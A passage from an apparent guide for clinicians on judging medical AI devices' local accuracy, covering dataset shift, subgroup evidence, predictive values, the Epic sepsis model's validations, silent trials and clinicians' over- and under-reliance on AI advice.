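| | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| Source | Two hospital networks | Five US health systems |
| Collection dates | Not given | Not given |
| Average age | 62 | 65 |
| Patients over 79 | 10% | 19% |
| Patients with Disease X | 20% | 20% |
| ECG machines | Not given | Models A, B, C and D, about a quarter each |
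| Reference standard | Echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG | Echocardiogram in the 30 days after the ECG |

### Source and dates

A model learns how inputs were related to outcomes in the hospitals and years its training data came from. If treatment or referral habits differ elsewhere, or have changed since, the same inputs can be associated with different outcomes.

Changes in treatment have already left INFLUENCE's training data out of date. Its first version used data from more than 37,000 Dutch patients diagnosed between 2003 and 2006, according to *The value of time-dependent risk predictions in a screening context*. Version 2.0 used patients diagnosed in 2007, 2008 and early 2012. By then doctors were giving more women drug treatment before surgery (neoadjuvant treatment), but the data included too few of these women for the model to cover them. Version 3.0, built on diagnoses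 from 2012 to 2016, has separate models for them. A clinician still using 2.0 for such a patient would get a risk estimate that looked normal but was based on women treated differently.

The ECG summary gives no dates for either dataset. In the same draft, the FDA recommends that makers tell the agency when and at which sites they collected the data, so a clinical lead can reasonably expect the maker to have this information. The summary describes the two training networks as "diverse" but gives too little detail for a reader to compare them with a local hospital.

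### Inclusion and exclusion criteria

The developers of the ECG device excluded from the test patients under 22, patients with pacemakers, and anyone whose recording came from another make of machine, was not 10 seconds long, or had missing or corrupt leads. The pacemaker exclusion matters most. A pacemaker starts the heartbeat from the tip of a wire, so the signal takes a different route through the muscle and the tracing changes shape. Nobody has measured how the model responds to such tracings. The exclusion appears only in the account of the test, so a clinician who read only the indications for use would think a patient with a pacemaker was eligible.

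Inclusion criteria can be just as restrictive. Every test patient had an echocardiogram within 30 days of the ECG, so someone presumably had a reason to order one in most cases. The device's stated benefit is screening where cardiac imaging may not be available. Patients screened there may have no symptoms, and milder disease or none. The test included few people like them unless the hospitals also scanned healthy volunteers.

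Software can also exclude patients automatically. The ECG device shows an error message when a recording fails its quality checks. The FDA warns that a strict check may discard difficult cases along with bad recordings, which makes the device look more accurate than it is. The FDA recommends recalculating the result with every rejected case counted as wrong. For example, if 1,000 patients have the disease and the software rejects 50 of their tracings and catches 84% of the other 950, counting the rejected tracings as misses lowers the sensitivity to about 80%. The summary does not state how many tracings the software rejected.

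A narrow range of disease severity in the data causes a related problem. INFLUENCE 2.0 did not cover T4 tumours, which have grown into the skin or chest wall, because too few patients had them, according to Van Maaren and colleagues. Even in the data for version 3.0, 97% of the women without neoadjuvant treatment had tumours staged pT1 or pT2 (no more than 5 cm across). These figures don't show that the model fails for advanced tumours, but a model with almost no advanced cases to learn from has to apply a pattern found in small tumours to large ones, and the pattern may not hold.

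A device's sensitivity also depends on how severe the disease is in the patients tested. Suppose the ECG device catches 95% of patients with very thick heart walls but only 60% of those just over 15 mm. If 80% of the diseased patients in the test have very thick walls, its sensitivity is 88%. In a clinic where only 20% of diseased patients have very thick walls, its sensitivity is 67%. The summary gives the 15 mm cut-off but not the number of patients close to it.

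### Equipment and shortcut learning

An ECG reaches the model as a list of voltages, which depend partly on the recording machine's filters and sampling rate. The four compatible machines take 500 readings a second. A machine taking 250 would supply half as many for the same 10 seconds, and unless the software rejected or converted the recording, the model would read the heartbeat at the wrong speed. A hospital should check the exact model of every ECG machine that will feed the device, including older ones still in use on the wards.

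A model can also learn to predict disease from equipment in the image. Training rewards any feature that predicts the reference standard, even one unrelated to the disease, and relying on such a feature is called shortcut learning. One of the FDA's examples is photographs of melanoma that include a ruler. If rulers appear mostly beside malignant lesions, a model can score well by detecting rulers, but it will then miss a melanoma photographed without one. The FDA doesn't name a product with this problem. It says the problem is especially hard to detect when the test data contain the same shortcut.

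One input to INFLUENCE 3.0 is whether a woman had immediate breast reconstruction. Van Maaren and colleagues attribute its association with recurrence to the fact that women with a better outlook have the operation more often. At a hospital that offers reconstruction to nearly everyone, having had it is not much of a sign of a good outlook, so the model's risk estimate could be wrong.

The ECG device would be at risk if a training hospital had recorded most of its Disease X patients on one machine, perhaps in a specialist clinic. The summary reports similar sensitivity on all four machines in the test, which is some reassurance. It does not state which machines supplied the training data, so it is worth asking the maker.

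### Subgroup numbers

When test data are reported as percentages, it is easy to miss how few people some results are based on. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients made up 0.3% of the test data, or about 75 people. If Disease X was as common among them as in the whole sample, about 15 had it. A device that caught 13 of those 15 would have a sensitivity of 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 62% to 96%. That interval is too wide to show whether the device is excellent or poor for these patients.

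The developers trained the model on only half of the 30,000 patients and kept the rest for tuning it and checking the tuning. The training data therefore included about 45 patients from this group, perhaps nine of them with the disease. With so few examples, a model can reach good overall accuracy without learning anything specific to the group.

The FDA's example model card includes a warning that performance in patients under 40 may not be fully characterised, because they were only 10% of participants (2,500 people in the test). It has no such warning about Pacific Islanders, although the test included only 75, so clinicians can't assume a group was large enough just because the card lists no limitation for it.

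Women made up 50.5% of the test patients, but the summary gives no results by sex. If equal numbers of men and women had the disease, an overall sensitivity of 84% could mean 90% in men and 78% in women. The summary reports results by race, age and machine separately, so a reader cannot tell how many patients over 79 had their ECG on machine B.

### The reference standard

The reference standard may be only a stand-in for what clinicians care about, known as a proxy label.

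For INFLUENCE 3.0, the developers searched a national pathology database for signs of recurrence, and registrars then read the files of the women it flagged. The developers assumed that all the other women had no recurrence. They checked this method against an earlier group whose files registrars had read in full, and it found only about 80% of recurrences. Some doctors diagnose a recurrence without a biopsy, and those cases never enter the pathology database.

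If the missing cases were spread evenly, the model would estimate a true risk of 5% as about 4%. Ordinary testing would not reveal this. The developers found that predicted and observed risks differed by about one percentage point or less, but the observed risks came from the same incomplete records. They argue that such errors usually make a model look worse at ranking patients than it is. That is plausible if cases are missing at random, but if doctors skip biopsies mainly in frail older women, the model will underestimate their risk.

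The ECG device's reference standard is more direct, but it still defines the disease by wall thickness. A patient with a 14 mm wall counts as healthy and one with a 15 mm wall as diseased, although an echocardiogram cannot reliably separate the two. Long-standing high blood pressure can also thicken the wall. Because the model learned to detect thickening rather than its cause, a flag does not establish that a patient has an inherited muscle disease. The 30-day gap between the ECG and the echocardiogram matters less, since wall thickness usually changes slowly. The same gap would be a serious flaw for a condition that can change within days, such as fluid in the lungs.

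### Independence of the test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases gets into development. For example, a random split can put one of a patient's ECGs in the training data and another in the test data. The model may then score well by recognising that patient's tracing.

The extreme form is testing a model on its own training patients, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Van Maaren and colleagues did this deliberately, to measure the inflation and correct for it. One of their models predicted cancer in the other breast among women who had had neoadjuvant treatment. Its five-year AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, was 0.84 on its training patients and 0.73 after correction. The AUC of a simpler statistical model fell from 0.64 to 0.60. The more flexible model's AUC was inflated more, and AI models tend to be very flexible.

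The FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. The ECG summary calls its two datasets independent, but it labels the training networks Hospitals A and B and the test sites A to E without saying whether the shared letters refer to the same places. If they do, 41% of the test patients came from networks that also supplied training data. The device did no better at A and B than at C, D and E, so an overlap would probably not have inflated the result much, but the maker should still be able to say briefly whether there was one.

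Readers who skim the summary could also overestimate the device's sensitivity. The table comparing the device with an older product gives 87%, which comes from the development data, but sensitivity in the independent test was 84%.

### Three patients

A 67-year-old woman attends a cardiology clinic with breathlessness. The clinic records her ECG on machine B and books an echocardiogram. The test data included about 5,750 patients in their sixties and more than 6,000 recordings from that machine. The patients tested also had a clinical reason for an echocardiogram. The evidence therefore covers her, except that results by sex are missing. Her clinician can use the device's output as one piece of evidence, for instance when deciding how soon she needs the echocardiogram.

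A 58-year-old man with a pacemaker has his ECG recorded on machine C. He meets the written indications, but the evidence does not cover him because the developers excluded patients with pacemakers from the test. Pacing also changes the ECG tracing, which is a reason to expect errors. His clinician should disregard the output, whether positive or negative, and order an echocardiogram if he needs one.

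A 34-year-old woman with no symptoms has a routine ECG on machine D at a practice without ultrasound. The data include her age group and machine, but the test patients under 40 had all had echocardiograms, while she is having an ECG only because the practice screens everyone. The evidence only partly covers her. A flag is a fair reason to refer her, though it is more likely to be a false alarm than in the cardiology clinic. A negative result should provide little reassurance, and if a close relative had the disease, a clinician following the device's instructions would investigate further.

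### How much real devices disclose

Clinicians will often have less information than this. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public documents for all 903 devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The documents reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and were unclear for the remaining 180.

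Of the 505 studies, 12 were randomised, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 193 used existing records. The documents gave no design for the other 259. Only 145 studies (equal to 16% of all 903 devices) had results or data for each sex, and 117 (13%) had them for age groups.

These counts cover only what makers published. Some of the missing studies and subgroup results may exist in confidential files, but a clinician choosing a device has the same public documents as the researchers. A randomised trial would also be excessive for some products on the list. Recalled devices were less likely to have a reported study (30%, against 57% of those still available). This might mean that untested devices fail more often, but the difference may have little to do with the AI, because Windecker and colleagues also found that two-thirds of the recalled products included hardware, compared with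 a quarter of the rest.

### Large datasets and missing groups

A larger dataset, which a vendor may cite when asked about fit, reduces error due to chance but not an error that affects every record. The recurrences missed in the Dutch data, for example, would still be missing from a database ten times as large. Diversity helps only with the characteristics that vary. A sample that matches the US population by race may still come entirely from specialist hospitals, and its smallest racial groups will make up as small a share of the sample as they do of the population.

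INFLUENCE 3.0 shows that a model built on a large dataset can still perform poorly on other patients. Its model for women without neoadjuvant treatment used data from 49,631 Dutch patients. *Belgian validation of the INFLUENCE 3.0 model* (van der Vorst, Grimberg and colleagues, October 2026) reports how the tool performed on 8,548 women treated in Leuven, Belgium. For cancer in the other breast in this group, the five-year AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.53 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.59), so the tool was barely better than chance at identifying which women would develop it. The researchers found the cause hard to pinpoint, but the Dutch registry had no data on family history or inherited risk, which probably limited the model from the start. Several of the tool's developers co-wrote the study, which makes the poor result more credible.

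The same study is also good evidence against rejecting a device because a group is missing from its data. No Leuven patient was in the training data, yet the tool predicted recurrence in the same breast or nearby nodes quite well. Its AUC was 0.73 in women without neoadjuvant treatment and 0.83 in women with it, compared with 0.77 in the Dutch data in both cases. The 0.83 is based on only 28 recurrences, so the apparent improvement may be chance. Even so, at the same new hospital, the tool worked for one outcome and failed for another, and nobody could have known which from the description of the training data.

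How cautious to be depends on whether the difference plausibly affects what the model uses. A pacemaker alters the ECG tracing, so there is good reason to expect errors before anyone has measured them. For a Samoan patient there may be no such reason, only a lack of evidence, and if a clinic without ultrasound refused to use the ECG device, the patient would lose a screening test that others get. It is more sensible to use the device, arrange an echocardiogram if it flags the patient, treat a negative result as weak evidence, and include such patients in local testing. A hospital may have to pool its cases with other hospitals for this testing, because another 15 patients with the disease would leave the device's accuracy in this group almost as uncertain as before.

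## Working out local accuracy and testing before use

The hypothetical ECG device in the FDA's draft guidance has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 55% in its maker's test, so just over half of the patients it flags have Disease X. In a clinic where the disease is a tenth as common, the same device with the same sensitivity and specificity would have a PPV of about 9%. A clinical lead can calculate the PPV for their own clinic before buying the device, using one formula and an estimate of how common the disease is there.

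### Predictive values and prevalence

Prevalence is the share of the people tested who have the condition. It affects both the PPV and the negative predictive value (NPV), which is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the condition.

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

NPV = (specificity × (1 − prevalence)) ÷ [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

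The formulas are easier to understand with patient counts. The ECG device has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. The FDA calculates the results for 1,000 patients at a prevalence of 20%, and the second column repeats the calculation for 2%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have Disease X | 200 | 20 |
| True positives | 168 | 17 |
| Missed cases | 32 | 3 |
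| False positives | 136 | 167 |
| Correctly cleared | 664 | 813 |
| PPV | 55% | 9% |
| NPV | 95% | 99.6% |

In both clinics, the device wrongly flags 17% of people without the disease. The second clinic has a few more such people, so it gets slightly more false positives, but it gets nine-tenths fewer true positives. The first clinic therefore gets 0.8 false positives for each true positive, and the second gets about 10.

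A high NPV for a rare disease mostly reflects how rare the disease is. The device's NPV is 99.6%, but a device that never flagged anybody would have an NPV of 98% in the same clinic.

The local prevalence must come from the patients who will have the test, not from everyone the hospital treats. If nobody knows it, the lead can calculate the PPV for a range of values. Here the PPV is about 5% at a prevalence of 1% and about 21% at 5%, so most of this device's alarms are false at either prevalence. For a single patient, whose risk may be well above or below the clinic's average, doctors can do the same calculation with likelihood ratios.

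### Moving the threshold

The table below shows the number of missed cases and false alarms at three operating thresholds for 1,000 patients at 2% prevalence. The FDA's example reports accuracy at only one threshold, so the figures in the top and bottom rows are invented, but plausible for a device of this quality.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Found | Missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
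| Low | 95% | 65% | 19 | 1 | 343 | 5% |
| As tested | 84% | 83% | 17 | 3 | 167 | 9% |
| High | 60% | 95% | 12 | 8 | 49 | 20% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one finds about two more patients and causes 176 more false alarms. That could be a good exchange if the follow-up is a quick and harmless scan and a missed case can be fatal. The AMA suggests that emergency triage tools should favour sensitivity for this reason, even if that means more false alarms. It is a poor exchange if the department can manage only 100 extra scans. The choice depends on the harm each kind of error does and on what follow-up the hospital can provide, so accuracy figures alone cannot settle it. The hospital should also stay within the thresholds that the maker's labelling allows.

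### Confidence intervals and calibration

The 95% confidence interval for the ECG device's PPV is 54.1% to 56.4%. It is narrow because the test included 25,000 patients, but it accounts only for chance variation in which patients were tested, so the PPV can still be 9% in a different kind of clinic.

Calibration matters when a device reports a risk instead of a yes or no. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk have the condition. To check this, a hospital groups patients by predicted risk and compares each group's prediction with what happened. Poor calibration is most harmful when a treatment decision depends on a risk threshold, such as offering a drug to everyone with a risk above 10%. It often appears when a model is moved from a place where the disease is common to one where it is rare, because the predicted risks are then usually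 too high.

The AUC does not reveal this problem. Halving every risk that a model predicts would not change the AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but every prediction would be half what it should be.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a published accuracy figure not holding up locally involves a sepsis prediction model. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

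*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), and only 12% of those involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

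Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

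Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team. A higher threshold would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms, as Epic said, but it can only lower the sensitivity, which was already 33%. Changing the threshold would not change the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. An alert might help such patients, and there was one for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

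Later work at the University of Michigan suggested that the model was partly detecting what clinicians had already done. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024) describes an analysis of 77,000 adult inpatients. HealthITAnalytics reported that accuracy was about 53%, barely better than chance, when the researchers used only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. An order for a culture or an antibiotic predicts sepsis very well, but an alert that depends on one comes too late to be much use.

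Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in August 2022. The new version uses the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the old version. A clinician who reads a good result for "the Epic sepsis model" should therefore find out which version their hospital uses.

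The new version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model first. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same systems. For each system, the researchers then found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

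| Health system | AUC | Sepsis prevalence | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth has the best AUC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis is less common among its patients. The AUC does not reflect prevalence or show where to set the threshold. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of sepsis cases at Emory, but Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch the same share, so a hospital that copied Emory's setting could miss far more patients than it expected.

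The figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour for anyone without a blood count, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. If Michigan's excluded cases counted as missed, the model's sensitivity there would be about 42% instead of 60%. The model did not find these patients, though staff may well have recognised many of them without help.

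Another difficulty is that clinicians could see the alerts during the study. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not hide them because the hospitals depended on them. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered a culture and antibiotics, among other criteria, so an alert that prompted those orders could help create the case it appeared to predict. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the measured accuracy, but they found no change in the hospitals' sepsis rates after the switch, which is somewhat reassuring.

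### A silent run at Tufts

In 2024, three hospitals in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston ran the second version of Epic's sepsis model for 11 weeks without showing staff the scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 31,951 hospitalisations from that period. The model had no local tuning, and the analysis used the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

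The model did well when judged once per hospitalisation, with an AUC of 0.86, a sensitivity of 62% and a PPV of 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. This method uses the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. So a false alarm on Monday does not count if the patient develops sepsis on Thursday. Patients without sepsis also went home sooner, typically within five hours, which left less time for a false alarm.

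The researchers then judged each hourly prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the PPV to 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. This hourly method is closer to what a nurse experiences when alerts appear during a shift. The first method makes more sense if the hospital uses the score once, such as to put a patient on a watch list. A vendor who quotes an AUC for a tool that makes repeated predictions should be able to say which method produced it.

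The Tufts results by age show that a model can have a high AUC and still miss most cases. The AUC was highest for patients under 34, at 0.87, yet the model caught only 35% of their sepsis cases because few young patients scored above 25. These figures are rough, since the group had only 54 cases. Among patients over 69, the model caught 67% of cases but also flagged about a third of the patients without sepsis. The score is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% risk.

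Hospitals often mute an alert for some hours after it fires, and Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this to reduce alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hourly AUC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with the mute on.

### How to run a silent trial

In a silent trial, also called silent evaluation or shadow mode, a hospital runs the finished model on current patients but hides its output so that it cannot affect care. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. The reviewers also found that hospitals conduct them in widely different ways and that there are no clear guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*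 (2026).

Silent trials can find faults that a test on old records misses. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting which infants with a swollen kidney had an obstruction. The model's AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50 in the silent trial, so clinicians would have received predictions no better than chance if the hospital had started using it straight away. The developers traced the drop to differences in the infants' ages and in which kidney was affected, and to a change in the image format. After they corrected for these, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 in two further sets of silent trial data.

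A hospital could run one for the ECG device as follows.

1. **Set the terms in advance.** The team writes down the patients, software version, threshold, reference standard and acceptance limits before it sees any results, because it is tempting to relax a limit that the device has just missed. The maker in the FDA's example required the lower ends of the confidence intervals to be at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for PPV. The second limit would be useless in the clinic with 2% prevalence, where a device with 84% sensitivity would need a specificity above 98% to reach it. A limit on false alarms per case found would suit that clinic better.
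2. **Get approval.** When an NHS hospital trust ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode, its governance team could approve the work as a service evaluation, as *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains. In the US, an ethics board usually has to review the plan and decide whether the software is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*. The plan should state what happens if the trial uncovers a patient whose disease everyone missed.
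3. **Run the device on every eligible patient with the output hidden.** The team logs rejected recordings, missing inputs and delays as well as results. The people reading the echocardiograms must not see the device's output.
4. **Compare the output with the reference standard.** This is the hard part for a screening device, because patients who have an echocardiogram in ordinary care are not typical of people at a screening clinic. To measure sensitivity there, the hospital has to scan patients who would not otherwise have had a scan, including a random sample of those the device did not flag. That makes it a research study, with consent and a budget.
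5. **Examine subgroups.** The team checks results by age, sex, ethnicity and ECG machine, and looks at the individual missed cases for anything they have in common.
6. **Decide.** The hospital can go live, go live for some patients only, fix a fault and test again on new patients, or reject the device. It usually cannot retrain a vendor's model, but it can correct a wrongly connected data field or ask the maker to investigate.

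### How many patients it takes

The number of patients with the disease determines how precisely a trial can measure sensitivity. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d*, the usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 84% to within 10 percentage points takes about 52 patients with the disease (3.84 × 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01). To find them, a hospital would have to test roughly 2,600 people at 2% prevalence, or 260 at 20%. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples the numbers, to about 207 patients with the disease and, at 2% prevalence, more than 10,000 people tested. Specificity is much easier to estimate because nearly everyone tested is free of the disease. At 2% prevalence, the same 2,600 people would be enough to estimate it to within about 1.5 points.

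Even 52 cases may be too few for a strict acceptance limit. Suppose the device catches 44 of the 52, almost exactly the sensitivity its maker claimed. The confidence interval runs from about 73% to 92%, so the device fails if the lower end must be at least 75%. A device with a true sensitivity of 84% would need about 165 cases to have an 80% chance of passing, which means testing more than 8,000 people at 2% prevalence. A hospital that can find only 52 cases should set a looser limit at the start and accept that it is checking for a serious problem rather than confirming the maker's figure.

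### What a small hospital can do

A hospital that records 300 eligible ECGs a month would need nearly nine months to reach 2,600, and would still have to pay for the echocardiograms. The model card in the FDA's example proposes a one-month local run, which at this hospital would include about six patients with the disease. The hospital could check whether the device works with its systems in that time, but would learn very little about sensitivity.

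The card's alternative is to use historical data, which is more practical. The hospital can pull the stored ECGs of 52 patients whose echocardiograms showed a thick heart wall and 150 whose did not, and run the device on all of them. This gives the sensitivity to within about 10 points and the specificity to within about 6. The PPV in this sample would be meaningless, because the hospital chose how many patients had the disease, but the formula gives a usable estimate from the local prevalence. However, patients with a known diagnosis tend to have more obvious disease, so the measured sensitivity will probably be too high.

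A short silent run can then check the live connection, and it needs no echocardiograms if the hospital only counts flags. At 2% prevalence, the device should flag about 18% of patients, or 55 of 300, and chance alone would rarely take the count outside 42 to 68. If it flags 100, either the patients differ from what the hospital assumed or something is wrong with the device or its inputs. A count within that range does not prove that the device is flagging the right people.

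A small number of cases can also be enough to show that a device is very bad. If the sensitivity really were 84%, the device would catch five or fewer of the first 10 cases only about 1% of the time, so that result is a good reason to stop.

Some outcomes, such as length of stay, are easier to collect because hospitals already record them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. The trial covered 1,052 admissions to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London over six months, and the team could check the predictions without an extra test.

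For rare diseases, small hospitals are better off pooling their cases or using results from a similar hospital with the same software version and threshold. In the FDA's hypothetical example, the manufacturer promises all sites anonymised reports of the device's successes and failures elsewhere, and it is worth asking real vendors for the same. If no comparable results exist, the hospital can still use the device as an extra prompt for investigation, provided a negative result doesn't cancel anything clinicians would otherwise do.

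### Why accuracy does not show benefit

A correct flag helps a patient only if a clinician sees it and, because of it, does something that improves the outcome. In the 2021 sepsis study, the model correctly flagged 843 hospitalisations, but in 660 of them the patient received timely antibiotics anyway. Some of the 17 patients correctly flagged in the ECG example may already have a diagnosis, and others may need no treatment. Another 167 people, who don't have the disease, face unnecessary scans that staff have to spend time arranging.

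A silent trial cannot measure benefit, because nobody acts on the output. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers should treat an AI tool like any other intervention and judge it by patient outcomes, ideally in a randomised trial. Such evidence is rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. It linked 34 of them to registered prospective trials, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The search may have missed some studies, but outcome evidence would probably still be rare if they were included. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not design their 2026 validation to measure the sepsis model's effect on deaths or other outcomes, so it does not show whether the improved version saves more lives than the old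 one.

A hospital with several wards can gather some of this evidence itself by switching the device on in one ward after another, in random order, and comparing patients before and after. There will usually be too few deaths to compare, but comparing the time to antibiotics, or the number of scans that changed a patient's treatment, would at least show whether the alerts change care.

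## How clinicians over-rely and under-rely on AI advice

Experiments have found that clinicians accept much of the wrong advice they get from AI and give right advice less weight than it deserves. Most of these experiments are reading studies, in which clinicians work through stored or invented cases and their answers affect no patient. Trials in real care are larger and their results are more encouraging, but they seldom separate cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

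### Wrong advice in reading studies

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

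| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The gaps between cases with right and wrong suggestions probably overstate the harm, because they also include the help readers got from right suggestions. An error rate of 30% is also far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The study shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists, but its figures can't be used to estimate how often this happens in a screening clinic.

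The absence of a prompt can also mislead readers. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Comparing the same readers is a strength of the study, but it was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each read 20 scans of the brain's arteries twice, once with AI marks and once without. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 among very experienced readers.

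Long experience fully protected readers in the aneurysm study but only partly protected them in the BI-RADS study. This may be because an expert can look at a marked artery and see that it is normal, whereas a suggested BI-RADS category gives the reader nothing specific to check. The difference could also be due to chance, because the groups in the aneurysm study were very small.

Some of this deference has little to do with AI. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels.

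### Faulty advice from language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose, which may make it more persuasive than a mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of how physicians reason when that advice is wrong. According to Sánchez, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult the model. One group saw the model's ordinary suggestions, while the other saw suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. The second group reasoned less accurately despite their training. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

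*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the chance of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were unaided. A hospital that measured only the average effect could miss this harm if the AI was usually right.

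### Right advice that clinicians discount

Physicians can also gain almost nothing from access to a very good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%.

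In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI, an academic model from 2019, gave a probability for each condition. The researchers took the pooled opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, so they could make good use of information that the AI lacked.

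The radiologists did not ignore the AI. Its predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to its own. To find out how they combined the two, Agarwal and colleagues fitted this equation to their answers:

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(strength of AI evidence) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds)

Odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. The strength of the AI evidence is how many times as common the AI's prediction is in patients with the disease as in patients without it. A person who combined two independent pieces of evidence correctly would give each a weight of 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 30%, and the AI then makes a prediction that is 10 times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The probability should rise to 81%, but with the weights in the equation it rises to only 46%.

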